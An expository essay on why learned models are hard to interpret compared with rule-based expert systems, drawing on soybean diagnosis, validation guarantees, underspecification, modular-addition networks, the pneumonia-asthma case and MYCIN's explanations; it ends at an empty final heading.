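# Why learned models are hard to interpret, and how much prior knowledge induction needs

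## Written rules and learning from examples

A computer program that makes decisions needs a decision procedure, which is a fixed way of getting from the facts of a case to an answer, such as from a plant's symptoms to the name of a disease. People can write the procedure themselves as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", usually after long interviews with an expert. A program that runs on such rules is a rule-based system, mostly called an expert system in the literature of the 1970s and 1980s. People can also collect cases whose right answers they already know and give them to a learning algorithm, which searches for a function that reproduces those answers and can then be used on new cases. This is called inductive learning, and the resulting function is a learned model. The model may be a tree of yes-no questions, a list of rules or a neural network (a web of simple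 arithmetic units whose connection strengths the algorithm adjusts).

Until the 1990s, many researchers considered rule-based systems such as MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections, the frontier of machine intelligence. Learned models have since overtaken them on many tasks. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, attribute the decline of written rules to their need for existing knowledge, their poor scaling to complex problems and their repeated failures on new cases. Learned models are harder to explain, however, because they come from a search that keeps whatever predicts well without supplying reasons, whereas a person who writes a rule can usually say why it is there. Learning from examples also still requires some prior knowledge, though less than writing rules does, and researchers have long disputed how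 much less.

### One diagnostic task, done both ways

Researchers at the University of Illinois tried both methods on soybean diseases. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes PLANT/ds, a program that distinguishes 17 common diseases using 41 descriptors, which are facts about the plant and its surroundings that a grower can easily check in the field. The researchers gave the program two separate sets of rules.

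Plant pathologists supplied one set of rules by describing how they make a diagnosis. Their rule for powdery mildew has an important part (the disease appears in August or September, the leaves are abnormal, mildew grows on the upper leaf surface) and a supporting part (rainfall is below normal, temperature is normal or higher). Each part's score is the fraction of its conditions that hold, and the important part gets 80 percent of the weight. A plant with abnormal leaves and mildew on their upper surface in August, after normal rain and normal temperatures, scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The same plant scores 0.79 under the rule for downy mildew, so the program lists powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the lower leaf surface instead, the score for powdery mildew would fall just below the cut-off of 0.65, and the program would not list it.

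The other set came from an induction program, which worked from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Its rule for purple seed stain has two alternative lists of conditions. The first has eight conditions, including purple discoloration of the seed. The second leaves out purple discoloration and has only three: the leaves are normal, the seed is abnormal, and the seed is of normal size. A pathologist would probably not have written the second list. It presumably works because few other diseases in the data make the seed abnormal without shrinking it or affecting the leaves.

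On 340 cases, the induced rules ranked the right disease first 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the pathologists' rules. The right disease was somewhere in the program's list of diagnoses 100 percent of the time with the induced rules and 96.9 percent with the pathologists' rules. When the pathologists' rules did not rank the right disease first, they usually still listed it as an alternative.

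Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports a similar result from an earlier run of the experiment. Rules induced from 307 cases misdiagnosed only one of 376 new plants, while the rules of Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in soybean diseases, were 83 percent accurate. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93 percent, then gave them up and adopted the machine's as his own reference. The results of the two runs do not match exactly, and the data differ too. Mooney (1990) compared the versions in circulation and found one with 17 diseases and one with 19, while the account that the Illinois group published in 1980 had only 15. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, point out a more serious problem. The induction program in the 1980 comparison already contained knowledge that its builders had taken from experts, so the experiment compared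 experts' rules with a combination of learning and experts' knowledge.

### Why experts' rules were hard to get

Induction appealed at the time less for its accuracy than because rules were hard to get from experts. That was the job of the knowledge engineer, whose work Feigenbaum described in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) as applying AI research to problems that need an expert's knowledge. The engineer interviewed the expert, turned the answers into rules, ran them and returned to the expert with the mistakes. According to Bloomfield, in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, this typically took months of intensive effort. Much expertise is tacit, and what experts leave out of an interview can matter more than what they say, because it sets the context in which their stated rules apply.

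Michie thought that the more complex a skill is, the larger the part of it that nobody, including the expert, can put into words. If experts were instead equally slow to articulate every skill, engineers could simply put in more hours. His laboratory in Edinburgh tested his hypothesis, and he calls the results conclusive, though he prints no figures for them. As circumstantial evidence, he adds that after nearly ten years of knowledge engineering, no more than ten systems were earning money.

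Ben-David and Mandel asked business students to grade a hundred imaginary lecturers on four attributes, such as teaching method and attitude towards students, and then to write down the if-then rules behind their grades. Of the 39 who did the grading, only 14 completed the rules to their satisfaction. For each of the 14, the researchers trained models on 70 percent of the grades and predicted the rest. The students' own rules had a mean squared error of 1.27 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.32 for neural networks, and the network was more accurate than the rules for every student. The study was limited because the lecturers were imaginary and the students did not revise their rules, whereas people building an expert system would revise theirs. Jacobsen's improvement from 83 to 93 percent suggests how much revision can help. Still, the students' rules predicted their own grades poorly,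 even though they had no outside standard to meet.

The proposed workaround was to copy how a master trains an apprentice, mostly by showing well-chosen cases. Langley and Simon (1995), in *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction*, describe a Slovenian steel works that depended on one chemist to judge the oil-and-water emulsion cooling its rolling mill. After attempts to draw out his expertise in conversation failed, the developers collected examples of his decisions, induced a decision tree from them and installed it.

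Bloomfield doubts that this removes the bottleneck. Somebody must still choose the cases, the attributes that describe them and their possible values. If experts cannot state the basis of their skill, he asks, why should we trust them to pick examples that contain it? He takes an example from another critic, Fox. If every patient in a set of records has a different age, then age separates the diagnoses perfectly but may predict nothing. An expert would notice that problem, but might miss a spurious attribute that sounded plausible. Michie replies in effect that experts can easily name the relevant measurements, even when they cannot state whole rules. A project in Langley and Simon's survey falls somewhere between these positions. Decision trees for sorting faint objects in sky photographs did poorly until astronomers helped to devise further attributes, after which accuracy rose to 94 percent.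 The astronomers had the necessary knowledge, but supplied it only after the first trees did poorly.

### The vocabulary of learning

A learning algorithm's hypothesis space is the set of all functions it could return. For the soybean learner, this is every rule built by joining conditions on the descriptors with "and" and "or". No amount of data will make an algorithm return a function outside its hypothesis space. Bloomfield shows this with Expert-Ease, a commercial induction program of the 1980s. He gave it ten points on a plane, each labelled by whether it lay on the line Y = X. The obvious rule is "yes if X equals Y", but the program's trees could only compare one coordinate at a time with a fixed number, so it divided the plane into patches labelled yes or no. More points would have made the patches finer but would never have produced the line.

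Training data are the cases from which the algorithm builds a model, such as the 307 diagnosed plants in Michie's account. Validation data are further cases on which people score several candidate models to choose among them. PLANT/ds required such choices. Michalski and colleagues tried various formulas for combining evidence and set the cut-off for a diagnosis by experiment, at 0.65 for the pathologists' rules and 0.8 for the induced ones. Test data are cases not used to build or choose the model, such as the 376 new plants.

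A test measures generalization, the ability to be right about cases outside the training data. A good test score is evidence only about cases that resemble those in the test. At the steel works, the decision tree stopped working well after the factory changed its emulsion and its supplier.

Domain knowledge consists of facts about the particular task, such as that downy mildew grows on the underside of the leaf, or that a plant with normal leaves has no leaf spots to ask about. Inductive bias is broader and includes anything that makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data equally well. Suppose that "the seed is purple" and "the leaves are normal and the seed is abnormal but full-sized" pick out exactly the same plants in the training data. A learner that favours short rules will return the first. Without some such preference, no learner can generalize. Prior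 structure is bias that people build in on purpose before they see the data. It may come from domain knowledge or from a general assumption such as simplicity. For example, because months come in order, PLANT/ds can give partial credit to August when a rule specifies September.

### Three meanings of interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from input to output and judge whether that process is sound. Scientists often add a third requirement to these two.

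The weakest requirement is that a person can follow the steps. Anyone can recompute the 0.9 for powdery mildew by hand, and can follow the three-condition rule for purple seed stain just as easily.

Following a rule's steps does not supply its justification, the reason in the domain why it should hold. The only support for the short rule for purple seed stain is its record. Builders of induction systems often required that an expert find the induced rules plausible. Bloomfield regards this as a weak safeguard, since a rule can look reasonable to an expert without being valid or matching what the expert does in practice. He compares induced rules with Euler's formula for convex solids, which states that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. Mathematicians accept the formula because it has been proved, but a rule induced from an incomplete set of cases has no equivalent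 proof.

Researchers in the physical sciences also want to fit the result into what they already know. Rowan and Doostan reviewed sixteen papers on programs that extract equations from data, and found that "interpretable" meant short in all of them. In half, it also meant that a reader can tell how the formula behaves across a wide range of inputs, and in only two did it mean that the terms correspond to a physical mechanism. Rowan and Doostan think brevity is the wrong criterion. They imagine a program that has fitted the bending u of a beam under a force F as u = λ₁F − λ₂F², with both coefficients positive. An engineer recognizes an elastic response plus a stiffening effect, and distrusts the formula at large forces, where it predicts that the beam bends less as the force increases. If F were instead hours of study and u a test result, the formula would be just as short, but nobody could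 say what its terms stand for. The engineer could interpret the beam formula because of prior knowledge, and for the same reason learned little new from it.

A chess experiment in Michie's article shows that a program can have some of these properties without the others. The task was to recognize positions in which a king and knight will lose the knight to a king and rook within three moves, counting both sides' moves. Ross Quinlan ran his widely used induction algorithm, ID3, on 715 positions described by 49 attributes. In 34 seconds it produced a decision tree of 177 nodes, which ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand after months of work. Anyone can inspect each step in such a tree by starting at the top and answering the questions, yet a chess master who studied it could make no sense of any part of it. Michie's laboratory had the same difficulty with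 other chess material. Michie was untroubled by this in some applications but alarmed at the thought of it in the control software of nuclear power stations.

### Inductive and analytical learning

Besides induction from cases, machine learning includes analytical learning, which starts from a domain theory, a set of general statements about the task in logical form. As Langley and Simon describe it, the learner uses this background knowledge to prove why an observed case came out as it did, then condenses the proof into a rule for similar cases.

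Suppose a pathologist could write down a theory in which downy mildew grows on the underside of leaves and reaches the seed late in the season. Given one infected plant from September, an analytical learner would derive the mouldy seed from the theory. It would keep the facts used in the derivation, such as the month and the mildew, and discard other recorded facts, such as how many years the farmer had repeated the crop. An inductive learner would need many plants with different histories to find out that the number of years is irrelevant.

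The teaching slides *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning* give the standard contrast between the two methods. Inductive learning uses statistical inference to find a hypothesis that fits the data. It needs little prior knowledge, but it fails when data are scarce or the bias is incorrect. Analytical learning can work with scarce data because it uses deduction to find a hypothesis that fits a domain theory, but it fails when that theory is imperfect. For most practical tasks the theory is imperfect or missing, which explains much of the appeal of induction.

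Langley and Simon warn against treating the contrast as a law. Analytical methods learn from fewer cases in only some comparisons, and most work on them has aimed more at faster search than at accuracy. Domain experts also do not always find logical rules easier to understand than other representations. Many useful systems combine prior knowledge with learning from examples. At Enichem, an Italian chemical company, researchers had interviewed an expert to build a rule-based system for diagnosing faults in motor pumps. They later induced new rules from 209 examples he had labelled, using causal knowledge he also supplied to restrict which rules the algorithm could return. The induced rules were more accurate than the handwritten ones and replaced them.

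The contrast leaves two questions open. How much of a written rule's readability is lost when a model is accepted only because it fits the data, with no theory behind it? And since "little prior knowledge" still means some, what is the least that learning from examples requires?

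## How training and validation select a model without giving reasons

The search for a learned model repeats two steps, training and scoring, and neither involves anything like the reason a pathologist would give for a rule.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a team wants to train a neural network to identify soybean diseases from photographs, and has 50,000 photographs labelled by pathologists. The team sets aside 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, leaving 30,000 for training.

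Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are the connection strengths between its units. The algorithm starts them at random values. It then runs a small batch of photographs through the network and measures the error, which is how far the outputs are from the pathologists' labels. It uses calculus to find the direction to move each parameter to reduce that error, adjusts them all slightly in those directions, and repeats the process with the next batch. After many thousands of these steps, the training error is low.

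Low training error doesn't show that a network will do well on new cases, because a large network can memorize its training cases. The team therefore stops adjusting the parameters, runs the network on the validation photographs and counts the mistakes. Then the team changes a setting, such as the number of layers or the size of each step, retrains the network and counts again. After perhaps a thousand rounds, the team keeps the network with the fewest validation mistakes and scores it once on the test data.

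A team with only a few hundred cases cannot spare many for validation, so it uses k-fold cross-validation. With Michie's 307 soybean plants and ten folds, it would split the plants into ten groups of about thirty, train a model on nine groups, score it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been used once for validation. No model is scored on plants it was trained on. The team averages the ten scores to rate that choice of settings. Because each round produces a different model, the average describes the training procedure with those settings more than any one model. The team usually then trains an eleventh model on all the plants with the best-scoring settings, and puts it into use without having scored it on held-out cases.

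At the end of training and validation, the team has a file of parameters, a list of settings and a score, but nobody has had to explain why any parameter should have its value.

### What a good validation score guarantees

The validation score comes with a strong guarantee for a single model fixed before anyone looks at the validation cases. The model's true error is the share of mistakes it would make on an endless supply of cases from the same source. If the n validation cases are drawn independently from that source, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the validation error differs from the true error by more than e is at most 2·exp(−2ne²).

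For k models, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than e is at most k times as large. Set that product, 2k·exp(−2ne²), equal to a failure probability d that the team can tolerate, and solve for e:

e = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − d, each of the k validation errors then lies within e of its model's true error. For 1,000 models, 10,000 validation cases and d = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000), about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. A single model would have a margin of 1.4 points, so comparing a thousand widens the margin by less than one point, because the margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm.

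Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider a much larger search, in which a team uses 20,000 validation cases to pick the best of 100 million models. They conclude with 99 percent confidence that the chosen model's test error will exceed its validation error by less than 3.4 percentage points. Their printed formula, a one-sided version of the one above, gives a smaller figure, about 2.4 points.

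The calculation's only inputs are the number of models, the number of cases and the tolerated risk, and the only fact about a model that matters is how often it was wrong. How a model works doesn't affect the result, so a list of ten rules and a network with billions of parameters would both get the same 2.3 points. This is convenient for users, who can trust a score without understanding the model, but it also means that even a very good score is not evidence that the model gets its answers in a sensible way.

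The guarantee holds only if the models are fixed before anybody sees their validation scores and future cases come from the same source as the validation cases. The loop breaks the first condition because people go on changing the models after seeing the scores. The second condition failed at the steel works, where the decision tree stopped working after a change of emulsion.

### Using the same validation cases again and again

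A team looks at each score before it decides what to try next, so its later models depend on the validation data. An extreme example shows how much damage this can do. The labels are coin tosses, so no model can be right more than half the time on new cases. The team generates 1,000 models that guess at random and scores them on 10,000 validation cases. By luck, about half of the models score slightly above 50 percent. The team keeps those and reverses every answer the others give, which puts them above 50 percent too. Then it builds one more model, which takes a majority vote of the 1,000.

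Each voter has an edge of only about 0.4 percentage points. But all the voters have their edge on the same 10,000 cases, and the vote gets about 60 percent of those cases right. On new cases it gets 50 percent right. That gap of ten points is larger than the 2.3 points allowed by the formula for about a thousand fixed models.

The error is in setting k to 1,001, not in the formula. Depending on the scores, the final vote could have been any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, one for each pattern of keeping and reversing. With k set to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the formula allows nearly 19 points. To keep the guarantee, a team has to count every model the loop could have produced, including those it never built.

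Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, demonstrated the problem on data with no real pattern and proposed a remedy. The analyst uses the validation data only through an algorithm. If the training and validation scores roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the validation score with random noise added. Each answer then reveals less about the particular validation cases, so the analyst can ask many more questions before the answers become misleading.

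Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether ordinary research does comparable damage. They collected new test images for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and the smaller CIFAR, two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. If the field had been doing something like the coin-toss trick, the leading models should have lost their lead on the new images. Accuracy fell, but the ranking of the best models stayed essentially the same, as Goldblum and colleagues recount. Recht's group attributed the drop to small differences between the old and new images.

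Goldblum and colleagues think that their bound explains this result. The calculation with 100 million models does not fully explain it, because it requires the models to be fixed in advance, and benchmark models are not. Their better argument is that any architecture researchers might try is a short piece of code (they cite a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that takes 280 characters), and the set of all short programs exists before anybody sees a score. For a given training procedure and training set, the bound then covers every choice of architecture, including those made in response to earlier scores.

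The guarantee is weak, however. At seven bits per character, 280 characters allow 2¹⁹⁶⁰ programs, and with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images the formula gives a margin of about 12 points. That margin is far too wide to explain why the ranking held, though shorter encodings of the code would narrow it. A likelier explanation is that researchers mostly build on ideas that have worked before, which exploits the validation set far less than the voting scheme does.

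### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a completely reliable score may not settle which model a team should use. Statisticians have long known that, for many data sets, a large number of models are about equally good. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, as Rudin (2025) recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. The choice among these models would not matter if they also gave the same answers on all other data.

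D'Amour and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies had the same data, architecture and settings, and differed only in the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details of training such as the parameters' starting values. On ordinary test images, they averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so a team would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

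The researchers then scored the same networks on pixelated versions of the images. Average accuracy dropped to 19.7 percent, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times its earlier value. Random sampling of the 50,000 images would account for only about 0.2 points. So the fifty networks had learned different things about images, and the ordinary test had not revealed the differences.

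Pixelation is a harsh test, and nobody would deploy a network that is wrong four times out of five. D'Amour and colleagues also give examples where the stakes are more obvious, from medical imaging, medical genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records. They use the term "underspecification" to mean that a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, and that nothing in the procedure determines which one it returns. A team can add pixelated images to its validation data so that the score covers pixelation, but the same problem remains for conditions it hasn't tested, such as fog or a new camera.

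*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) provides a more recent but weaker example. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a formula with four terms and trained five kinds of model on them, all with low error. He then computed Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. The correct average for recent credit inquiries was 37.5 points, but the models' averages ranged from 35.6 to 41.8. Two models also ranked late payments above credit utilization, reversing the true order. Li attributes these differences to underspecification. But those two features are nearly tied in the true formula, at 24 and 25 points, so slight errors of fit could have swapped them. Li also compared only the models' explanations, which leaves open whether the models would make different lending decisions.

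### Networks that learned to add

Image networks are too large for anyone to say exactly how two of them differ, so researchers have studied tiny networks on a well-understood task, addition modulo a fixed number. On a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. The networks add in the same way, but their count restarts at a larger number.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump called grokking.

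The researchers worked out how the network adds. It turns each number a into an angle w·a and represents it by the sine and cosine of that angle, which amounts to a position on a circle. For two numbers a and b it then computes the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using the identities that students learn in trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

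For every possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)). The angle w is a whole-number multiple of 1/113 of a turn, so this cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer. With a single w, the next-best answer scores 0.998, which is barely lower. The network widens the gap by adding up the cosines for five different values of w, since a wrong answer that scores close to 1 with one value scores much lower with the others.

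Nanda and colleagues also tested their explanation by intervening on the network. Removing the five key frequencies (the values of w) reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while removing the other 95 percent of frequencies improved performance slightly. Replacing the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosines lowered the test loss, a finer measure of error than accuracy. These results would be hard to explain if the network were doing something else.

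They also found that the network had built its general method before test accuracy jumped. It memorized the pairs early in training, then gradually built the trigonometric circuit alongside the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking parameters, had removed the memorized part. A team that tracked only test accuracy would therefore have missed most of the circuit's formation.

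Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that training such a network does not always produce the same algorithm. They trained two kinds of network on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each input contributes to the result. The other kept those contributions constant. The network with ordinary attention appeared to add angles, as in Nanda's account, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

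The network with constant attention appeared to use another method, the Pizza, which averages the two numbers' positions on a circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2. The point halfway between 10 and 6 lies towards 8, on the same line through the centre. Both pairs add up to 4, since 16 is equivalent to 4 on a clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so finding the line gives the sum. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is that of 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network avoids this problem by using several circles with the numbers arranged in different orders.

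Both networks solve the task. A score would not show which method each one uses, but other measurements did. In the Pizza network, the strength of the right answer depended heavily on how far apart the two numbers were. On a scale where 1 means that distance has no effect, the Pizza network measured 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. When the researchers cut each network down to a single circle, the Pizza network got no pairs right at certain distances, while the Clock network's accuracy did not vary with distance.

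For a while, this was the clearest example of networks succeeding at the same task with different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute it in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two of Zhong's trained networks, one of each type, and examined the inputs to the first layer of units after attention. In both networks, these inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that averaging produces, and the units responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the units, the Clock's representation cannot arise there. They found a different shape, a torus, in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

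*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues that a single abstract procedure covers both the Clock and the Pizza. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in a very different network, an image generator that does modular arithmetic on images.

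Zhong's measurements hold whichever side is right: the two networks respond differently to distance and fail in different ways. Specialists disagree about whether these differences make them two algorithms or two variants of one, which depends partly on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. The example is therefore weaker evidence of underspecification than it first seemed, and the fifty image networks are better evidence. The example shows opacity more clearly. Specialists still disagreed about what these networks compute more than two years after Zhong's paper appeared, even though the task has only 3,481 possible inputs, the right answer to each is known, and anyone can download the parameters.

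### Asthma and pneumonia

High-scoring addition networks did give the right answers, but in a well-known medical case, a model scored higher by learning a pattern that could have killed patients.

*An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (Cooper et al., 1997) compared learning methods on the records of about 14,000 hospital patients with pneumonia. The models had to predict which patients would die, so that a hospital could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the rest. Neural networks did very well on held-out patients. But a rule-learning method trained on the same records produced a readable rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

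Doctors believe the opposite because asthma makes a lung infection more dangerous. The rule was still true of the records because hospitals knew asthmatics were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The records showed the combined effect of the illness and the treatment. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had made them look safe.

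Some invented figures show why validation could not detect this. Suppose 11 percent of all patients in the records died, but only 6 percent of those with asthma, and 20 percent of the asthmatics would have died if they had stayed at home. The held-out patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care, so about 6 percent of the asthmatics among them died as well. A model that gives asthmatics a risk of 6 percent therefore gets a better validation score than one that gives them 20 percent. Ten times as many patients would only have made the 6 percent estimate more precise.

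The validation score measures how well a model predicts deaths under the care that patients received, but the hospital needed to know who would die without that care. No amount of held-out data from the same wards can show this, and hardly any hospital would send asthmatics home to collect data that could.

The researchers found the problem because one of their models, the rule learner, was readable, and a doctor who reads "asthma lowers risk" knows that something is wrong. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could find it by inspecting the network. Removing asthma from the inputs would have fixed the one pattern they knew about. They worried about others that the rule learner had not revealed, so they decided against using the network on patients.

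Caruana, who had worked on the original project, returned to the data with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used a model that gives each patient a separate score for each feature, plus some scores for pairs of features, and adds them up. Each feature has its own graph, which a doctor can inspect. The asthma effect appeared again. So did similar effects for heart disease and chest pain, probably because people with those conditions also tend to get care quickly. Because the model adds the scores, the researchers could correct the asthma graph by hand without changing the rest of the model.

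Readability helped here only because the pattern contradicted medical knowledge. Bloomfield's objection to expert approval of induced rules would still apply to a false pattern that sounded plausible.

### Where the opacity comes from

People call a model opaque for several different reasons, and a cure for one often leaves the others untouched.

The simplest is size. A person can follow any single step of Quinlan's chess tree, but not 177 nodes at once. But size is a poor guide to how complicated a model's method is. Nanda and colleagues' network has roughly 225,000 parameters, judging by the dimensions they give. What it does was hard to work out, but a page of trigonometry describes nearly all of it.

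It was hard to find partly because networks spread a feature over many units. No single unit in Nanda's network holds the cosine of w(a + b). The researchers found it by combining the activity of 512 units in particular proportions, which they could not have learned by reading the units one by one. In the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined, a typical first-layer unit receives the sum of two waves, one for each input number. The team could see the disc only after grouping all the units that share a frequency and analysing each group as a whole.

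Even after researchers isolate a feature, they may have no name for it. One feature in Nanda's network is how far round a circle you get by taking *a* steps, each 35/113 of a turn. Mathematicians happen to have the vocabulary to describe this, though nobody learns to add that way. A feature in a model of pneumonia or credit risk might be something doctors or bankers have never needed a word for.

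In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to name a model's concepts in advance. Their company, Guide Labs, labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts and built a language model that uses those concepts for part of its computation. Part of each prediction still depends on an unlabelled remainder.

A model can be free of all these difficulties and still lack a justification. The rule "asthma lowers risk" is short, involves one feature and uses ordinary words, but the records could not provide a reason why it should hold for patients whom a hospital has not yet treated. Logging every step of training would not provide one either. A team could find that a certain parameter rose by 0.002 because this reduced the error on a certain batch of patients. That would fully explain where the number came from, but it would not give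 a medical reason for it.

Madsen and colleagues make a related criticism of explanations that people extract after training. Standard training does not tie any human-readable explanation to the computation that produces the answer, so an explanation can sound reasonable and still be wrong about the model. They are arguing for their own alternative, but the point applies generally to training and validation, which reward only correct answers.

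People can sometimes supply the missing justification themselves. Once Nanda and colleagues had identified the trigonometric identities, anyone could prove that the procedure gives the right sum for every pair of numbers, including untested pairs. The proof relies on the theory of addition on a circle, which mathematicians had worked out long before. Medicine has no comparable theory for deriving a patient's risk of dying, which is largely why hospitals use learned models.

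## How rule-based systems explain themselves, and how learned models compare

A rule-based system can show its user which rules it applied and in what order. Researchers at Stanford University built this ability into MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics, because they expected doctors to take advice more readily from a program that could explain it.

### Working backwards from a diagnosis

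Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, follow MYCIN through part of a consultation about an organism found in a patient's blood. The program's goal is to identify the organism. It first asks the doctor. If the doctor doesn't know, the program looks up every rule that could supply an identity and tries them in turn.

One of these is rule 009: if the organism is gram-negative (it loses the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain) and is a coccus (round), there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. To use the rule, MYCIN needs the stain result. No other rule can supply it, so MYCIN prompts the doctor, who answers that the organism is gram-negative. But the organism turns out to be a rod, so rule 009 fails.

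MYCIN also tries rule 003, which compares the organism with the known members of its category. If the blood sample came from a sterile source and the organism responds to air in the same way as a known member, MYCIN concludes that it is probably that member. MYCIN hasn't yet determined the category, so finding it becomes a new goal, which rule 037 can help with. If the organism is a gram-negative rod that is facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN has already established the first three facts. It has no rule for the fourth, so in question 15 of the consultation it asks the doctor whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

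The method is called backward chaining because it starts from a conclusion and works back to facts that somebody can supply. Each rule also has a certainty factor, a number for how strongly to believe its conclusion if all its conditions were certain. When they are not, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. In this consultation, the certainty that the organism is facultative is 0.8, and rule 037 has a factor of 0.8. If the doctor answers that the patient caught the infection elsewhere, the rule supports Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

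### Reading WHY and HOW off the chain

While it runs, MYCIN records every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, whether each rule succeeded, and any further goals those rules created. The record is a tree, with the identity of the organism at the top and question 15 near the bottom.

When MYCIN asks question 15, the doctor can type WHY instead of answering to find out what the question is for. The program moves one step up the tree and prints rule 037 in English, with the three conditions it has established, the one it is asking about, and the conclusion that would follow. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up another step and prints rule 003, which shows that the category is needed to find the identity. Typing HOW moves down the tree. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it cites rule 027. If the doctor asks the same about the stain,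 it cites the doctor's own answer to question 11.

The program generated these explanations automatically. The Stanford group built all the rules from a library of about 60 basic expressions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English, including one an expert had just added. It could also search the rules by their conclusions. To explain why it had not diagnosed *Neisseria*, it found the rules that could have produced that diagnosis and reported why each had not applied.

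MYCIN's explanations come from the same rules and record that produced its answer, unlike explanations that people extract from a neural network after training.

### A blind test against specialists

None of this would matter much if MYCIN's advice were bad. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult and varied cases from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed drugs from the same written summaries, before anyone had identified the organism. With the treatment the hospital had given, there were ten prescriptions for each patient.

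Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the ten prescribers was a program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases accepted by at least five of the eight judges | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
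|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5% (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Fellow in infectious diseases | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first with 52 favourable ratings out of 80, against 50 for the best faculty specialist. A statistical test rejected the idea that all ten prescribers were equally good, but the student's low score would account for much of that result. Ten patients is also a very small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The results support the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists in a narrow field, but not that it prescribed better.

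The judges also disagreed a good deal with one another. In all three cases where MYCIN's prescription did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while many judges wanted two drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism. In one of these cases, four of the eight judges had also chosen penicillin alone. Such disagreement is a problem for anyone who builds a rule-based system from expert opinion, because another expert might have supplied a different rule.

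### What the rules left out

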